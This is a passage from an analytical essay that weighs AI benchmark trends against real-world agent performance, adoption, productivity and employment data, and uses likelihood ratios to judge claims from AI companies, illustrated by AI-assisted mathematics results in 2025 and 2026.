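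Over a longer period Kokotajlo looks steadier. Every median Kokotajlo gave from November 2020 to April 2026 fell between 2027 and the end of 2030, so the expected date has drawn nearer over time. Lifland's median moved from 2060 to 2031 in four years, a much larger correction. The panel's experts run the opposite risk of revising too little. Between mid-2025 and spring 2026, as AI progress exceeded several of their forecasts, those who answered both surveys raised their average estimate of AI's importance in 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-point scale. They may have good reasons to separate test results from long-run importance, but such a small change hardly counts as a response to large surprises.

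The group's return to a 2027 forecast will be testable within about a year. Since August 2026, its forecasts have assumed that AI develops as fast as is technically possible. But Lifland and colleagues are urging companies to pause, and if the companies do, nobody will be able to tell whether the forecast was right.

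## From better test results to effects on work and the economy

Most forecasters underestimated AI's test scores and revenue, but they were right to expect little effect on employment or output so far. Several things must happen before better test results show up in economic statistics. A system that passes tests must also do real work reliably. Companies must then adopt it and usually reorganise other work around it before they produce more or spend less. The change must also be large enough for statisticians to detect.

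People who make the growth argument often skip these steps, and a shortfall at any of them reduces the final effect. Suppose AI can do half the work in an industry, half the companies adopt it, and it saves them a fifth of the cost of that work. The industry's costs then fall by only 5%.

### Real research tasks at OpenAI

OpenAI has published unusually detailed figures on how its agents perform in ordinary work. They cover tasks that its researchers actually wanted done, not ones that somebody designed as a test. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often agents finished such tasks without human help. Success on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled between March and October, and it rose even faster on longer ones, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

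| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on tasks of two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% time horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
| Implied 80% time horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The last two rows are rough estimates, made by fitting the kind of curve METR uses to each month's two success rates, with 2.8 and 5.7 hours as the typical task lengths. The 80% horizons are especially uncertain because they are far shorter than any task in the two bands. By these estimates, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, not much slower than in METR's tests, as agents became much better at long tasks they used to fail. The 80% horizon grew by less than a third in seven months because agents became hardly more dependable on short tasks.

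A 50% success rate can be very useful when failures do little harm and are easy to spot, but it is much less useful when someone has to check every result, since checking may take nearly as long as doing the work.

Some of the improvement may not come from better models. OpenAI warned, according to EconoTimes, that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents. Success rates would rise even with the same model if researchers learned to avoid tasks that agents do badly, but the figures would understate progress if researchers began to trust agents with harder work. Tasks counted as successes can also include human help. In OpenAI's earlier report, from September, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed someone to intervene, as The Rundown AI reported, and the charts left out tasks with uncertain outcomes.

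Agents can also run for many hours without adding much to output. The median OpenAI researcher said they would hypothetically give up 40% of their team's headcount for three months of access to the best agents (The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026)). If six people with agents are worth ten without them, agents raise output per person by about two-thirds. Yet each researcher's agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per day. The real benefit is probably larger than two-thirds because, as Tadepalli pointed out, the comparison was with GPT-5.2 rather than with no AI. Even so, nearly six days of agent activity seem to be worth much less than six days of a colleague's work. OpenAI expected overall progress to be slower than its activity figures suggest, because research has many other bottlenecks.

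### Naam's comparison of tests and real work

The technology writer Ramez Naam argues that extrapolations from tests greatly exaggerate what AI can do at work. The introduction to his earlier essay *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) credits him with predicting the solar and battery revolutions long before most people understood them, so he is not a habitual sceptic about exponential growth.

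Naam uses data on how AI performs inside OpenAI and Google to estimate its time horizon there, meaning the length of task it completes 80% of the time. He then converts scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests, into the time horizons they would imply on METR's scale. For matching models, the converted horizon is 33 times the one inside OpenAI and 41 times the one inside Google. The horizons in the original AI 2027 scenario are more than 110 times as long as those inside either company.

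He also estimates a horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model available on 1 September. That is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure and 177 times Google's, which puts the internal horizons at about 12 minutes for OpenAI and nine minutes for Google. The OpenAI figure is close to the 16 minutes implied by the company's October success rates.

The size of the gap depends heavily on the choice of an 80% success rate. If OpenAI's internal 80% horizon is 12 minutes, a ratio of 33 implies an 80% test horizon of about 6.6 hours. METR's 50% horizons have typically been five times as long as its 80% ones, so this model's 50% test horizon would be about 33 hours. That is 15 times the 2.2 hours implied by OpenAI's October data, so the gap would be less than half as large at 50% as at 80%. Naam also finds that the gap is widening, because OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than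 the extrapolations predicted. The estimates in the table agree with him at 80% but show much faster growth at 50%.

One of the three objections Naam answers is that the Epoch index may be the wrong measure. It has no natural unit, so converting it into hours relies on a relationship between the index and METR's horizons that may not hold for newer models. The objection is strongest against the 26.7-hour estimate, since METR considers its own measurements above 16 hours unreliable. It is weaker against the comparison of matching models, because a gap of more than tenfold would remain even if the conversion made their horizons three times too long.

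Critics also suggest that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1% in February. But The Rundown AI explains that "leading" means completing most of a task under human supervision, and that Claude supplied some of the ratings, so the figure can't be compared with OpenAI's success rates. If Anthropic is ahead, that could help explain why the best model available was so far ahead of OpenAI's internal results, but not why OpenAI's models do so much worse at work than on tests. Naam complains that Anthropic has not published comparable data, and the redactions in METR's report leave outsiders little to compare.

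One objection is that some of the tasks people give agents are impossible, perhaps because a file is missing or the idea is wrong. A human researcher would fail at these too, though a good one might notice sooner that they were impossible. If 15% of tasks are impossible, no system can succeed more than 85% of the time, which makes an 80% horizon a very demanding standard. Removing that 15% from OpenAI's October figures would lengthen the implied 80% horizon from 16 minutes to about 34. If 30% were impossible, it would be about 78 minutes. Impossible tasks could explain a good part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

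So the gap appears to be real, but its size is very uncertain. A constant gap would delay the effects of AI without preventing them. A gap of a factor of 33, for example, is about five doublings, which would mean a delay of about 22 months at METR's pace of one doubling every 131 days. If the gap keeps widening, the delay will grow, and the trend in test results will become a poor guide to AI's effects on work.

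### Work whose results are hard to check

One cause of the gap is that tests favour work with clear answers. A program either passes its checks or fails them, often within minutes, so a company can train a model on a very large number of scored attempts. A researcher may need months to learn whether a new research direction was a good choice. Newsroom America explains that such slow feedback makes it harder to apply reinforcement learning, which has driven much of the recent progress in programming and mathematics, to this kind of research.

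The data behind the growth argument come mainly from the kinds of work that AI is easiest to train on. Much of the economy depends on judgements that are harder to score, such as a manager's choice of whom to hire or a lawyer's advice to a client.

AI models did poorly when METR asked them to design evaluations and score philosophical arguments, but there are signs of progress. METR rated the evaluation designs of newer models, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar", whereas a year earlier the best were "clearly below" it. Ratings like these can show improvement but not a doubling time. Matt Putz of METR expects trends on such tasks to remain difficult to establish.

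Faster production can also leave people with more to check. In October 2026, OpenAI withdrew three of its AI-generated mathematics manuscripts the day after publication because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. Errors may be harder to find in work that lacks the precise standards of mathematics, such as a flawed business plan that looks convincing until it fails.

### Adoption, profits and reorganisation

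A quarter of American businesses use AI, and more than 60% of computing and publishing firms do, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of American employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16% used it every day. The 53% is higher than the Census Bureau's overall figure partly because Gallup counts employees, many of whom work for large companies, while the Census Bureau counts businesses, most of which are small.

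Neither figure measures how much work AI does. Todd estimated that AI assisted with 5.7% of work tasks at the end of 2025. If AI cut the time for those tasks by a quarter, which is only an assumption, workers would save 1.4% of their total time. That is less than a year's normal growth in productivity, and workers might not spend all of the saved time on more work.

People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a randomised trial that METR ran in early 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI, although they believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools are much better now, so the trial no longer shows how AI affects programming speed, but it is still a good reason to distrust surveys about time saved. According to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), newer trials are harder to run because many developers now have agents working on several tasks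 at once, so the time taken to finish each task is no longer a good measure of their productivity.

Price can slow adoption too. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices in October. At that rate, a company would spend $600,000 per employee over a year of 250 working days, far more than most employees earn. Few jobs need that much AI, though, and the price of any given level of performance is falling quickly.

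Companies that adopt AI often find that the parts of a job it doesn't speed up limit their gains. Suppose a programmer spends 40% of the week writing code and the rest on meetings, planning and checking. If AI makes the coding ten times as fast, it takes only 4% of a normal week, but the other work still takes 60%. The same output now takes 64% of the time, so the programmer can produce about 1.6 times as much. Larger gains require changes to the rest of the job, such as fewer approvals or smaller teams.

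*The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), by the economic historian Paul David, describes the same problem with electricity in factories. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned a long shaft, and belts carried the power to each machine. Many owners replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shaft, and gained little. The larger benefits came after engineers gave each machine its own motor and arranged the machines to suit the flow of work. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but productivity in American manufacturing did not surge until the 1920s.

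So far, most companies report that AI has had no effect on their profits. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* found that the share reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%. This is discouraging for the growth argument, but AI can have real benefits that don't show up in profits. If every accountancy firm uses AI to cut costs and competition then forces down fees, the firms' profits will be unchanged and their customers will be better off.

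### Output and jobs so far

Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That growth rate was at the low end of its range over the past two years and close to the average since the Second World War. The whole economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the same quarter, as Axios reported in *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026). This economic growth is to some extent evidence of AI's impact, but that impact came partly from investment in AI rather than from the benefit of using it.

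*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), by the economist Jason Furman, estimates that building data centres has so far raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the accompanying stock market boom. These are total effects, not yearly additions to growth. They are small compared with what companies are spending because most of the money goes on imports. When an American company buys a $30,000 chip made in Taiwan, investment rises by $30,000, but GDP excludes imports, so the purchase itself adds nothing.

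Construction raises GDP even if nobody uses the building. During the telecom bubble, new cable counted as output in the year companies laid it, although much of it then sat unused. Under the growth argument, AI will make other work more productive, and Furman calls the evidence for that so far "debatable and not large". If companies stop expanding their data centres, the boost from construction will fade, but a productivity gain from using AI would last.

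Employment figures are more striking but harder to interpret. A study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, described by Axios in *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), found that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The country has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have if the pre-pandemic trend had continued. This shortfall comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, and the study names AI as a possible cause.

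AI is unlikely to have caused the early decline in white-collar employment, which began when ChatGPT was five months old and agents could do very little. Higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom are plausible alternatives. The 1.5 million figure is also right only if the old trend would have continued, and critics reject the same kind of assumption in the growth argument. AI may well have contributed more since 2025. But the whole shortfall is less than 1% of American jobs, so even if AI caused all of it, the effect would be hard to see in national productivity figures, though it would matter a great deal to the people affected.

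### Why the effects might still be small

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who write about the limits of AI, argue that AI will take decades to spread through the economy because people, companies and laws change slowly, however fast the technology improves. They expect adoption to be even slower in medicine and other fields where mistakes are dangerous.

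One of their examples is a tool from the health-software company Epic that was meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It did well in Epic's own evaluation but missed two-thirds of cases in use. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so some of its apparent successes were cases a doctor had already recognised. Because of experiences like this, hospitals reasonably test new systems slowly.

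Many AI researchers expect much faster change. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, describes their view that superintelligence would transform the world very soon after it arrived, perhaps compressing a century of technological progress into a decade. The disagreement is largely about how much companies would have to adapt. If AI remains a tool, they must redesign jobs around it, as factory owners did with electric motors. An AI system that could do a whole job, or run a new company, would avoid much of that delay. But it would still face some of the obstacles that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, because it would need licences, customers, factories and the results of medical trials.

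#### Investment that the statistics miss

Small productivity gains could also mean that companies are preparing for larger ones. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2021), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, point out that a broadly useful technology requires investment that national accounts mostly leave out, such as retraining staff and redesigning how they work. Suppose a company normally produces $100 million of goods a year and assigns 5% of its staff to reorganising its work. Its measured output falls to $95 million, and the accounts record lower productivity, although the reassigned staff are building something valuable. If the reorganisation later lifts output to $110 million, the accounts show a sudden improvement but not the earlier investment that produced it. Measured productivity first falls below its true level and later rises above it, in the shape of a J.

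Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that correcting for such investment in computers and software would raise the level of American productivity at the end of 2017 by 15.9%. The timing of productivity growth from computers also offers some support for a delay. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth picked up less than a decade later. But computers and electricity are both famous successes, and a technology that never became useful would also take companies time and money at first. A disappointing start therefore doesn't show that a recovery is coming.

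#### Tasks that AI cannot yet do

Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for Epoch AI, argues that economists underestimate AI because they consider only the tasks it can already do. His main example is a forecast by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise output by about 0.7% over ten years. Acemoglu multiplied three estimates. AI could affect about 20% of work, measured by wages. Automation would be cheap enough to be worthwhile for 23% of that, and it would save about 15% of the cost:

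0.20 × 0.23 × 0.15 ≈ 0.7%

Falling prices alone could make this figure too low, because they would make automation worthwhile for more tasks. If companies automated everything in the exposed 20%, the gain would be 3%. That would be substantial but not transformative, so a very large impact requires AI to do much more than the work Acemoglu considered.

Erdil expects this. He reproduces a 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do that omits programming, mathematics, image generation and answering questions. An economist who had estimated AI's future value from that table would have missed most of what people now pay for. Erdil's point is a good reply to Acemoglu, but it also weakens the growth argument. If most of the value will come from tasks AI cannot yet do, a curve that measures its progress on tasks it can do is little help in predicting when that value will arrive.

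For such tasks, Erdil prefers to reason from the human brain, which proves that a system with limited computing power can do them. He assumes that discovering equally good methods could take anywhere from the amount of computation researchers had already used to 10⁴⁵ operations, an upper limit based on evolution, and he treats each order of magnitude in that range as equally likely. Researchers might cover three of perhaps 15 orders of magnitude by 2030, which gives a 20% chance of success. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then suggests that the true figure is probably higher than 10%. This method allows for new abilities, but the answer depends almost entirely on a range of 15 or more orders of magnitude that nobody knows how to narrow.

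#### What economists expect

In 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, superforecasters and the public the same questions about AI's effects on growth, productivity, employment and inequality. Participants also made forecasts for particular scenarios, including one in which AI progresses rapidly and outperforms people at many kinds of work by 2030. Economists typically expected only slightly faster growth overall. Even in the rapid scenario, their median forecast was for growth one or two percentage points above its usual rate, which would be historic but well short of explosive growth.

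The participants disagreed more about what highly capable AI would do to the economy than about how soon it would arrive. Disagreement about the economic effects can also create a wider gap between forecasts. Suppose two economists both give rapid progress a 40% chance and expect 2% growth without it. If one expects 3% growth with rapid progress and the other expects 8%, their overall forecasts are 2.4% and 4.4%. If they instead agree on 4% growth with rapid progress but give it chances of 10% and 40%, their forecasts are 2.2% and 2.8%. Better predictions of test scores would do little to settle the disagreement about economic effects.

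Economists know more than AI researchers about how new technologies have affected growth, but no past technology has outperformed people at most mental work. Economists' forecasts are therefore a good reason not to assume that better AI will cause explosive economic growth, but they are weaker evidence about what would happen if AI could replace most workers.

### How to tell a delay from a small effect

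Comparing industries would help test whether AI is raising productivity, because advocates can explain any disappointing figure as a delay and critics can attribute any good one to something else. If AI raises productivity after a delay, computing and publishing, where most firms already use it, should improve before hotels and construction. If the industries that use AI most are still no more productive by about 2030 than their earlier trends would predict, the case for a large impact will be much weaker.

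Comparisons between companies could give an earlier answer. Well-run companies often adopt new technology first, so higher productivity among AI users wouldn't be enough to show that AI caused it. Researchers would need to compare each company's progress before and after adoption with that of similar companies that adopted later. If the J-curve account is right, early adopters should do worse at first and then pull ahead, and the share of companies reporting higher profits should rise. If that share stayed at 37% for another few years despite much heavier use, it would be evidence against the J-curve account.

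Data on white-collar employment are more informative when compared with output. If AI is replacing workers, companies should hire fewer people in jobs that AI does well while producing as much as before. If output in those industries falls too, weak demand is the more likely explanation for the reduced hiring.

OpenAI's figures on delegated work could show what is delaying productivity gains from AI. If agents soon complete day-long tasks at least 80% of the time and productivity still does not improve, the delay must come mainly from companies, customers and laws, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect. But if agents remain dependable only on tasks of a few minutes, the main problem is still the systems rather than slow institutions, because the systems are not ready for most of the work people want to give them.

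## How to weigh growth data against a record of exaggeration

OpenAI's figures on delegated work could help explain why AI has raised productivity so little, but OpenAI benefits when those figures look good. Much of the other evidence about AI also comes from sources that benefit from favorable results. Readers therefore need to consider each claim or measurement together with the record of whoever reports it, and they can use probability theory to do so.

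### Odds and likelihood ratios

Bayes' rule is the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence arrives. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 30% means odds of 0.30/0.70, or about 0.43. The rule is then

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *Argument Content and Argument Source* (Hahn, Harris and Corner, 2009) treats it as a natural measure of how informative evidence is. If the ratio is 1, the evidence is equally likely either way and should not change anyone's mind.

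Suppose someone gives AI a 30% chance of having a large impact within ten years, and then meets one of the following pieces of evidence. All the probabilities are invented:

| Evidence | Probability if a large impact is coming | Probability if it is not | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A promoter predicts a large impact | 0.95 | 0.90 | 1.06 | 31% |
| An outside group measures fast growth | 0.60 | 0.15 | 4 | 63% |
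| A promoter declines to predict a large impact | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.5 | 18% |

The promoter's prediction raises our belief in a large impact by only one percentage point, because we would expect to hear it almost as often if no such impact were coming. The measurement multiplies the odds by four, from 0.43 to 1.71, which is a probability of 1.71/2.71, or 63%.

The last row shows why admissions are stronger evidence than boasts. Promoters rarely play down their own technology, so the odds halve when one does. OpenAI's report on its agents gives a low success rate for writing the code that serves models and a high one for monitoring training runs. The low rate is easier to believe because OpenAI had less reason to exaggerate a poor result.

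Repeated predictions add less evidence than they seem to. If ten promoters predicted the same thing independently, their predictions together would raise the 30% to about 42%. If nine of them were repeating the tenth, all ten would raise it only about as much as one would. Most people who quoted UUNet's figure for internet traffic were repeating it in this way.

### How exaggeration weakens a claim

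The philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann worked out how to learn from a source that may not be reliable. Bovens and Hartmann (2002), in *Bayesian networks and the problem of unreliable instruments*, applied the idea to scientific instruments, but it works for people too. As Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, describe the model, a reliable source always reports the truth, while an unreliable one might as well be tossing a coin, which may be biased. If r is the probability that the speaker is reliable, and a is the probability that an unreliable speaker would make the claim anyway, then

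likelihood ratio = (r + (1 − r)a) / ((1 − r)a)

Under this formula, a speaker who has a 60% chance of being reliable (r), and who otherwise answers by tossing a fair coin (a = 50%), has a ratio of 4 and is as informative as the measurement. If missed deadlines cut r to 30%, the ratio drops to 1.9, and at 5% it is 1.1. The promoter in the table also has r at 5%, but a strong bias towards optimism raises a to about 95% and lowers the ratio slightly further, to 1.06.

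As a promoter's record of exaggeration worsens, the ratio in this model approaches 1 but never goes below it. At worst, then, the promoter's word is worthless as evidence, and the listener should return to the original 30% rather than drop to zero. This is the weak form of the overpromising objection.

More spectacular claims don't make an unreliable speaker much more convincing. Hahn and colleagues gave a source a 60% chance of being reliable and calculated the effect of increasingly strong messages. Even a message with a likelihood ratio of nearly ten trillion could not bring the listener close to certainty, because the listener still had to allow for the chance that the source was unreliable. People seem to reason roughly this way. The researchers asked 97 school students how convincing a claim about a drug's safety should be. Having evidence from fifty experiments rather than one made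 more difference when the source was the journal *Science* than when it was a circular email.

#### When a claim counts against itself

The strong form of the objection holds only if the ratio is below 1, meaning the speaker makes the claim more often when it is false than when it is true. Collins and colleagues describe a second model, by Erik Olsson and Staffan Angere, that allows for this. Their example is a used-car dealer whose praise for one car over another is a reason to prefer the second car.

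An AI company could conceivably behave this way, talking more about the distant future because its models had stopped improving and it had nothing new to show. Suppose companies make bold forecasts with probability 0.60 when a large impact is coming and 0.90 when it isn't (these numbers are also invented). A bold forecast would then lower the probability of a large impact from 30% to 22%. But a critic has to show that promoters make more bold forecasts when prospects are worse. A list of missed dates isn't enough, because promoters also exaggerate when growth is real, as UUNet did about internet traffic while it was doubling every year.

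Critics can also count the same doubt twice, if they distrust a speaker because a claim seems implausible and then treat that distrust as a further reason to doubt the claim. In both models, an implausible claim should lower the listener's trust in the speaker, and Collins and colleagues found in experiments that it does. Suppose two listeners both think a speaker has a 50% chance of being reliable and, if unreliable, picks a prediction by tossing a fair coin. One listener gives a large impact from AI a 10% chance and the other gives it 90%. When the speaker predicts a large impact, the doubter's trust falls to 17% and the believer's rises to 64%.

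The doubter's belief in a large impact should still rise from 10% to 25%. If the doubter first lowers the speaker's reliability to 17% because of the claim, then uses that 17% to discount the same claim, belief rises to only 13%. Judging speakers by other, checkable claims is safer, much as a laboratory calibrates a thermometer in boiling water before measuring an unknown temperature.

### When distrust should reach the data

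When a company reports on its own systems, a critic has to ask how it chose which results to publish.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presented a selection of ten results on long-standing open problems. According to the programmer and blogger Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI spent less than $2,000 on each solution but did not say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A thousand failures at that price would cost at most $2 million, which OpenAI could easily afford.

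OpenAI disclosed the number of attempts when it released a much larger set of results on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI's model had tried about 4,000 open problems and produced results on 372 (9%). OpenAI counted 63% of the 372 as full solutions, or about 6% of the problems tried. An earlier announcement had given a success rate of 45%. Solving 6% of a list of major open problems is astonishing, but a mathematician who wants to know whether the model will solve a particular problem needs that rate, which the ten successes in August did not show.

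A company that reports only its best test scores makes them weaker evidence. Suppose a strong model passes a certain kind of test with probability 0.60 and a weak one with probability 0.05. A single pass is 12 times as likely from a strong model, so it raises the belief that the model is strong from 30% to 84%. Now suppose the company ran 20 independent tests and reported only one that the model passed. A strong model would almost certainly pass at least one, but a weak model would too 64% of the time. The same published result is now only about 1.6 times as likely from a strong model, and it raises the belief from 30% to only 40%.

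The choice of measure deserves the same suspicion. The October results included 90 of the "top 500" open problems in mathematics, but Leech and colleagues note that AI systems had judged which problems belonged on that list.

Redactions make a report misleading if the company removes only bad news, but merely less informative if it removes all technical secrets, whichever way the evidence points. METR had already seen and considered the material that Anthropic cut from METR's assessment of Anthropic's research, so biased redaction is less likely to have affected METR's conclusion than the evidence left in the published report.

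### Proofs, evaluators and lawyers

Some safeguards make a claim believable even when the speaker is unreliable. The best is a proof that a computer can check. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes how the company published many of its October proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer verifies every step. Leech and colleagues counted complete Lean versions for 42% of the results. The outcome of a Lean check doesn't depend on whether the person presenting the proof is honest.

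However, Lean verifies only the statement someone has typed into it, so a person has to check that this is the statement mathematicians cared about, which is often easy. In the most celebrated of the October results, the model proved that no zero of the Riemann zeta function has a real part above 7/8. These zeros determine how regularly the prime numbers are spaced. Leech and colleagues point out that the formal statement is nine lines long and uses Lean's standard definition of the function, which leaves little room for a trick.

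Outside evaluators can judge things that no computer can prove, such as whether a company's research is speeding up. They are most convincing when they choose the test. In *For centuries, math has been a human endeavor*, the Washington Post's Johnson reported that an effort called First Proof brought 30 mathematicians to Harvard in 2026 to grade AI answers to ten problems. Four AI systems between them passed seven, and the companies could not quietly drop the other three. Evaluators who work inside a company see more, but they depend on it for access and usually let it withhold some of what they find.

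The figures in a company's registration statement deserve more trust than an executive's post on social media. A company must file this statement to sell shares to the public in the United States, and if it contains a materially false fact, investors can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. This makes the company much less likely to invent revenue or customers in the filing.

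The law is a much weaker check on forecasts. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement just because it turns out to be wrong, although a company can still be liable for hiding facts that undermine it. An executive who sincerely expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 can say so in a filing. Legal liability makes such a forecast more likely to be sincere, but sincere forecasts can still be wrong, and many of the people who forecast robotaxis by 2020 presumably believed what they said.

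### Money, careers and the interests of sceptics

The enormous sums companies are spending, which advocates often cite, are better evidence than talk, but mainly evidence that the companies believe what they say. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that executives who believe AI will have a large impact build data centres with probability 0.90, and executives who don't believe it build them with probability 0.20. Building data centres then has a likelihood ratio of 4.5 in favour of sincere belief.

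To judge whether the executives' belief in a large impact is true, we also need to know how often they would hold it if one were coming and if one weren't. Suppose 80% would believe in the first case and 60% in the second. They would then build with probability 0.76 and 0.62, respectively. The ratio is only 1.2, so seeing them build raises our probability of a large impact from 30% to 34%. Telecoms companies were sincere when they spent heavily on cables that then sat unused. Spending is stronger evidence when the spenders have private information, such as the results of unreleased models, and weaker when they are using borrowed money or copying their rivals.

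Career choices can be informative in the same way. *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that Jacob Tsimerman won the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, in July 2026 and announced the same day that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. Tsimerman can judge an AI system's proofs far better than most investors. But the mathematician Noga Alon, who has seen several first-rate colleagues make the same move, thinks the reasons include good pay and a feeling that the most exciting work may be happening there.

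Sceptics have interests too. Some sell books and newsletters about AI hype, some work for rival companies, and some have skills that would lose value if AI did what its promoters expect. The same arithmetic applies to them. If a professional sceptic has a 95% chance of calling AI overhyped when no large impact is coming and a 90% chance when one is, that verdict lowers the probability of a large impact only from 30% to 29%. A critic who dismisses promoters because of their interests but quotes such sceptics as neutral experts applies the rule to only one side.

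But people with a stake in a claim can still be right about it. When OpenAI made a false claim about mathematics in October 2025, two of its loudest critics were Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's AI chief. Both worked for competitors, but they were right, and the facts were easy to check without trusting them.

### Mathematics from October 2025 to December 2026

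That claim concerned the problems of Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who posed thousands of questions. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website and marks each as open or solved. Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice-president for science, posted that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". Bloom replied that "open" on the website meant only that he personally knew of no solution (Nusca, 2025, *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?*). GPT-5 had found published papers that he had missed, and Weil deleted the post.

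Three people who watched what followed might want to know whether AI will help solve at least ten of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics by the end of 2026. The first believes what AI companies announce, the second treats each exaggeration as a reason to expect the opposite, and the third uses likelihood ratios.

In October 2025 the second observer looked the wisest. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI's 'Breakthrough' Is a Sobering Reality Check*, took the blunder as the latest sign that OpenAI's path to superintelligence was getting less clear. The third observer would have lowered the probability slightly, because a company whose model could solve open problems would probably have announced one of those solutions instead. But the correction mostly removed a piece of evidence without replacing it, and GPT-5 was still good at searching the literature. Bloom called its searches useful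 and impressive, and the mathematician Terence Tao, according to The Decoder, saw such searches as AI's most immediate use in mathematics.

A similar mistake followed on Christmas Day, when Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, announced that he and his friend Liam Price had used AI to solve Erdős problem 333. Within hours, another user found that Erdős had settled it himself in 1977. Ten days later the pair used GPT-5.2 Pro to solve problem 728, and this time nobody could find an earlier solution. A DeepMind-led team then reported that it had examined 700 problems Bloom listed as open, solved four, and found forgotten solutions to nine more. The second observer could still say that AI mostly found old answers, which was true for nine of those 13 problems.

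Informed people with no product to sell were still cautious. In early 2026 the mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI that contest problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad were a good baseline for what AI could solve.

That changed in May. Another DeepMind team solved nine of 353 open Erdős problems for a few hundred dollars each. Then, on 20 May, OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Nine leading mathematicians assessed the proof in a companion paper. Tim Gowers wrote that he would have recommended it to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's top journals, without hesitation, and that no earlier AI proof had come close. The second observer now had to distrust Gowers as well as OpenAI, only because OpenAI had published the companion paper.

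In July an Anthropic employee, Levent Alpöge, announced an AI-generated counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a famous claim about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed. Fortune (2026) reported that other mathematicians had verified it by the next morning. OpenAI's ten results followed in August and its 372 in October. In November Alpöge and internal Claude models proved the Riemann hypothesis, that all the important zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line.

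djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved in the six months to early December. The previous record for a whole year was four. The ranking uses how often papers mention each problem, so no AI company chose the list. Nor had AI mainly found counterexamples, which are often easier to find and check than general proofs. They made up a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems, compared with a quarter of human results over the previous decade.

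The third observer's beliefs might have developed as follows, starting from a 10% probability. The likelihood ratios are invented, and each one allows for what the observer already knew:

| Date | Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | OpenAI's claim and its correction | 0.9 | 9% |
| January 2026 | Problem 728 | 2 | 17% |
| May 2026 | The unit distance conjecture | 6 | 55% |
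| July and August 2026 | The Jacobian conjecture and OpenAI's ten results | 4 | 83% |
| October 2026 | Results on 372 problems | 10 | 98% |

The table illustrates the method rather than testing it, because good ratios are easy to choose after the event. But the broad pattern holds even from a much more sceptical start. Someone who began at 1%, quite a reasonable figure when the record was four such problems in a year, would have reached about 10% in May, 30% in August and 81% in October.

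The first observer ended up closest to the truth at the start of 2026, but for a poor reason. The same habit would have led them to believe that OpenAI had solved ten Erdős problems in 2025 and that hydrogen companies would build everything they announced. The second observer was right about one social media post, then wrong about the field for most of a year. By December 2026, they could follow their rule only by denying computer-checked proofs.

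#### Why mathematics is a favourable case

Mathematicians could correct false claims quickly, whereas a mistake in a forecast about jobs in 2030 could go uncorrected for years. Bloom needed no inside information to refute Weil, and a user of Bloom's website found the 1977 paper within a few hours. OpenAI took less than a day to withdraw the three October manuscripts affected by a sign error, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

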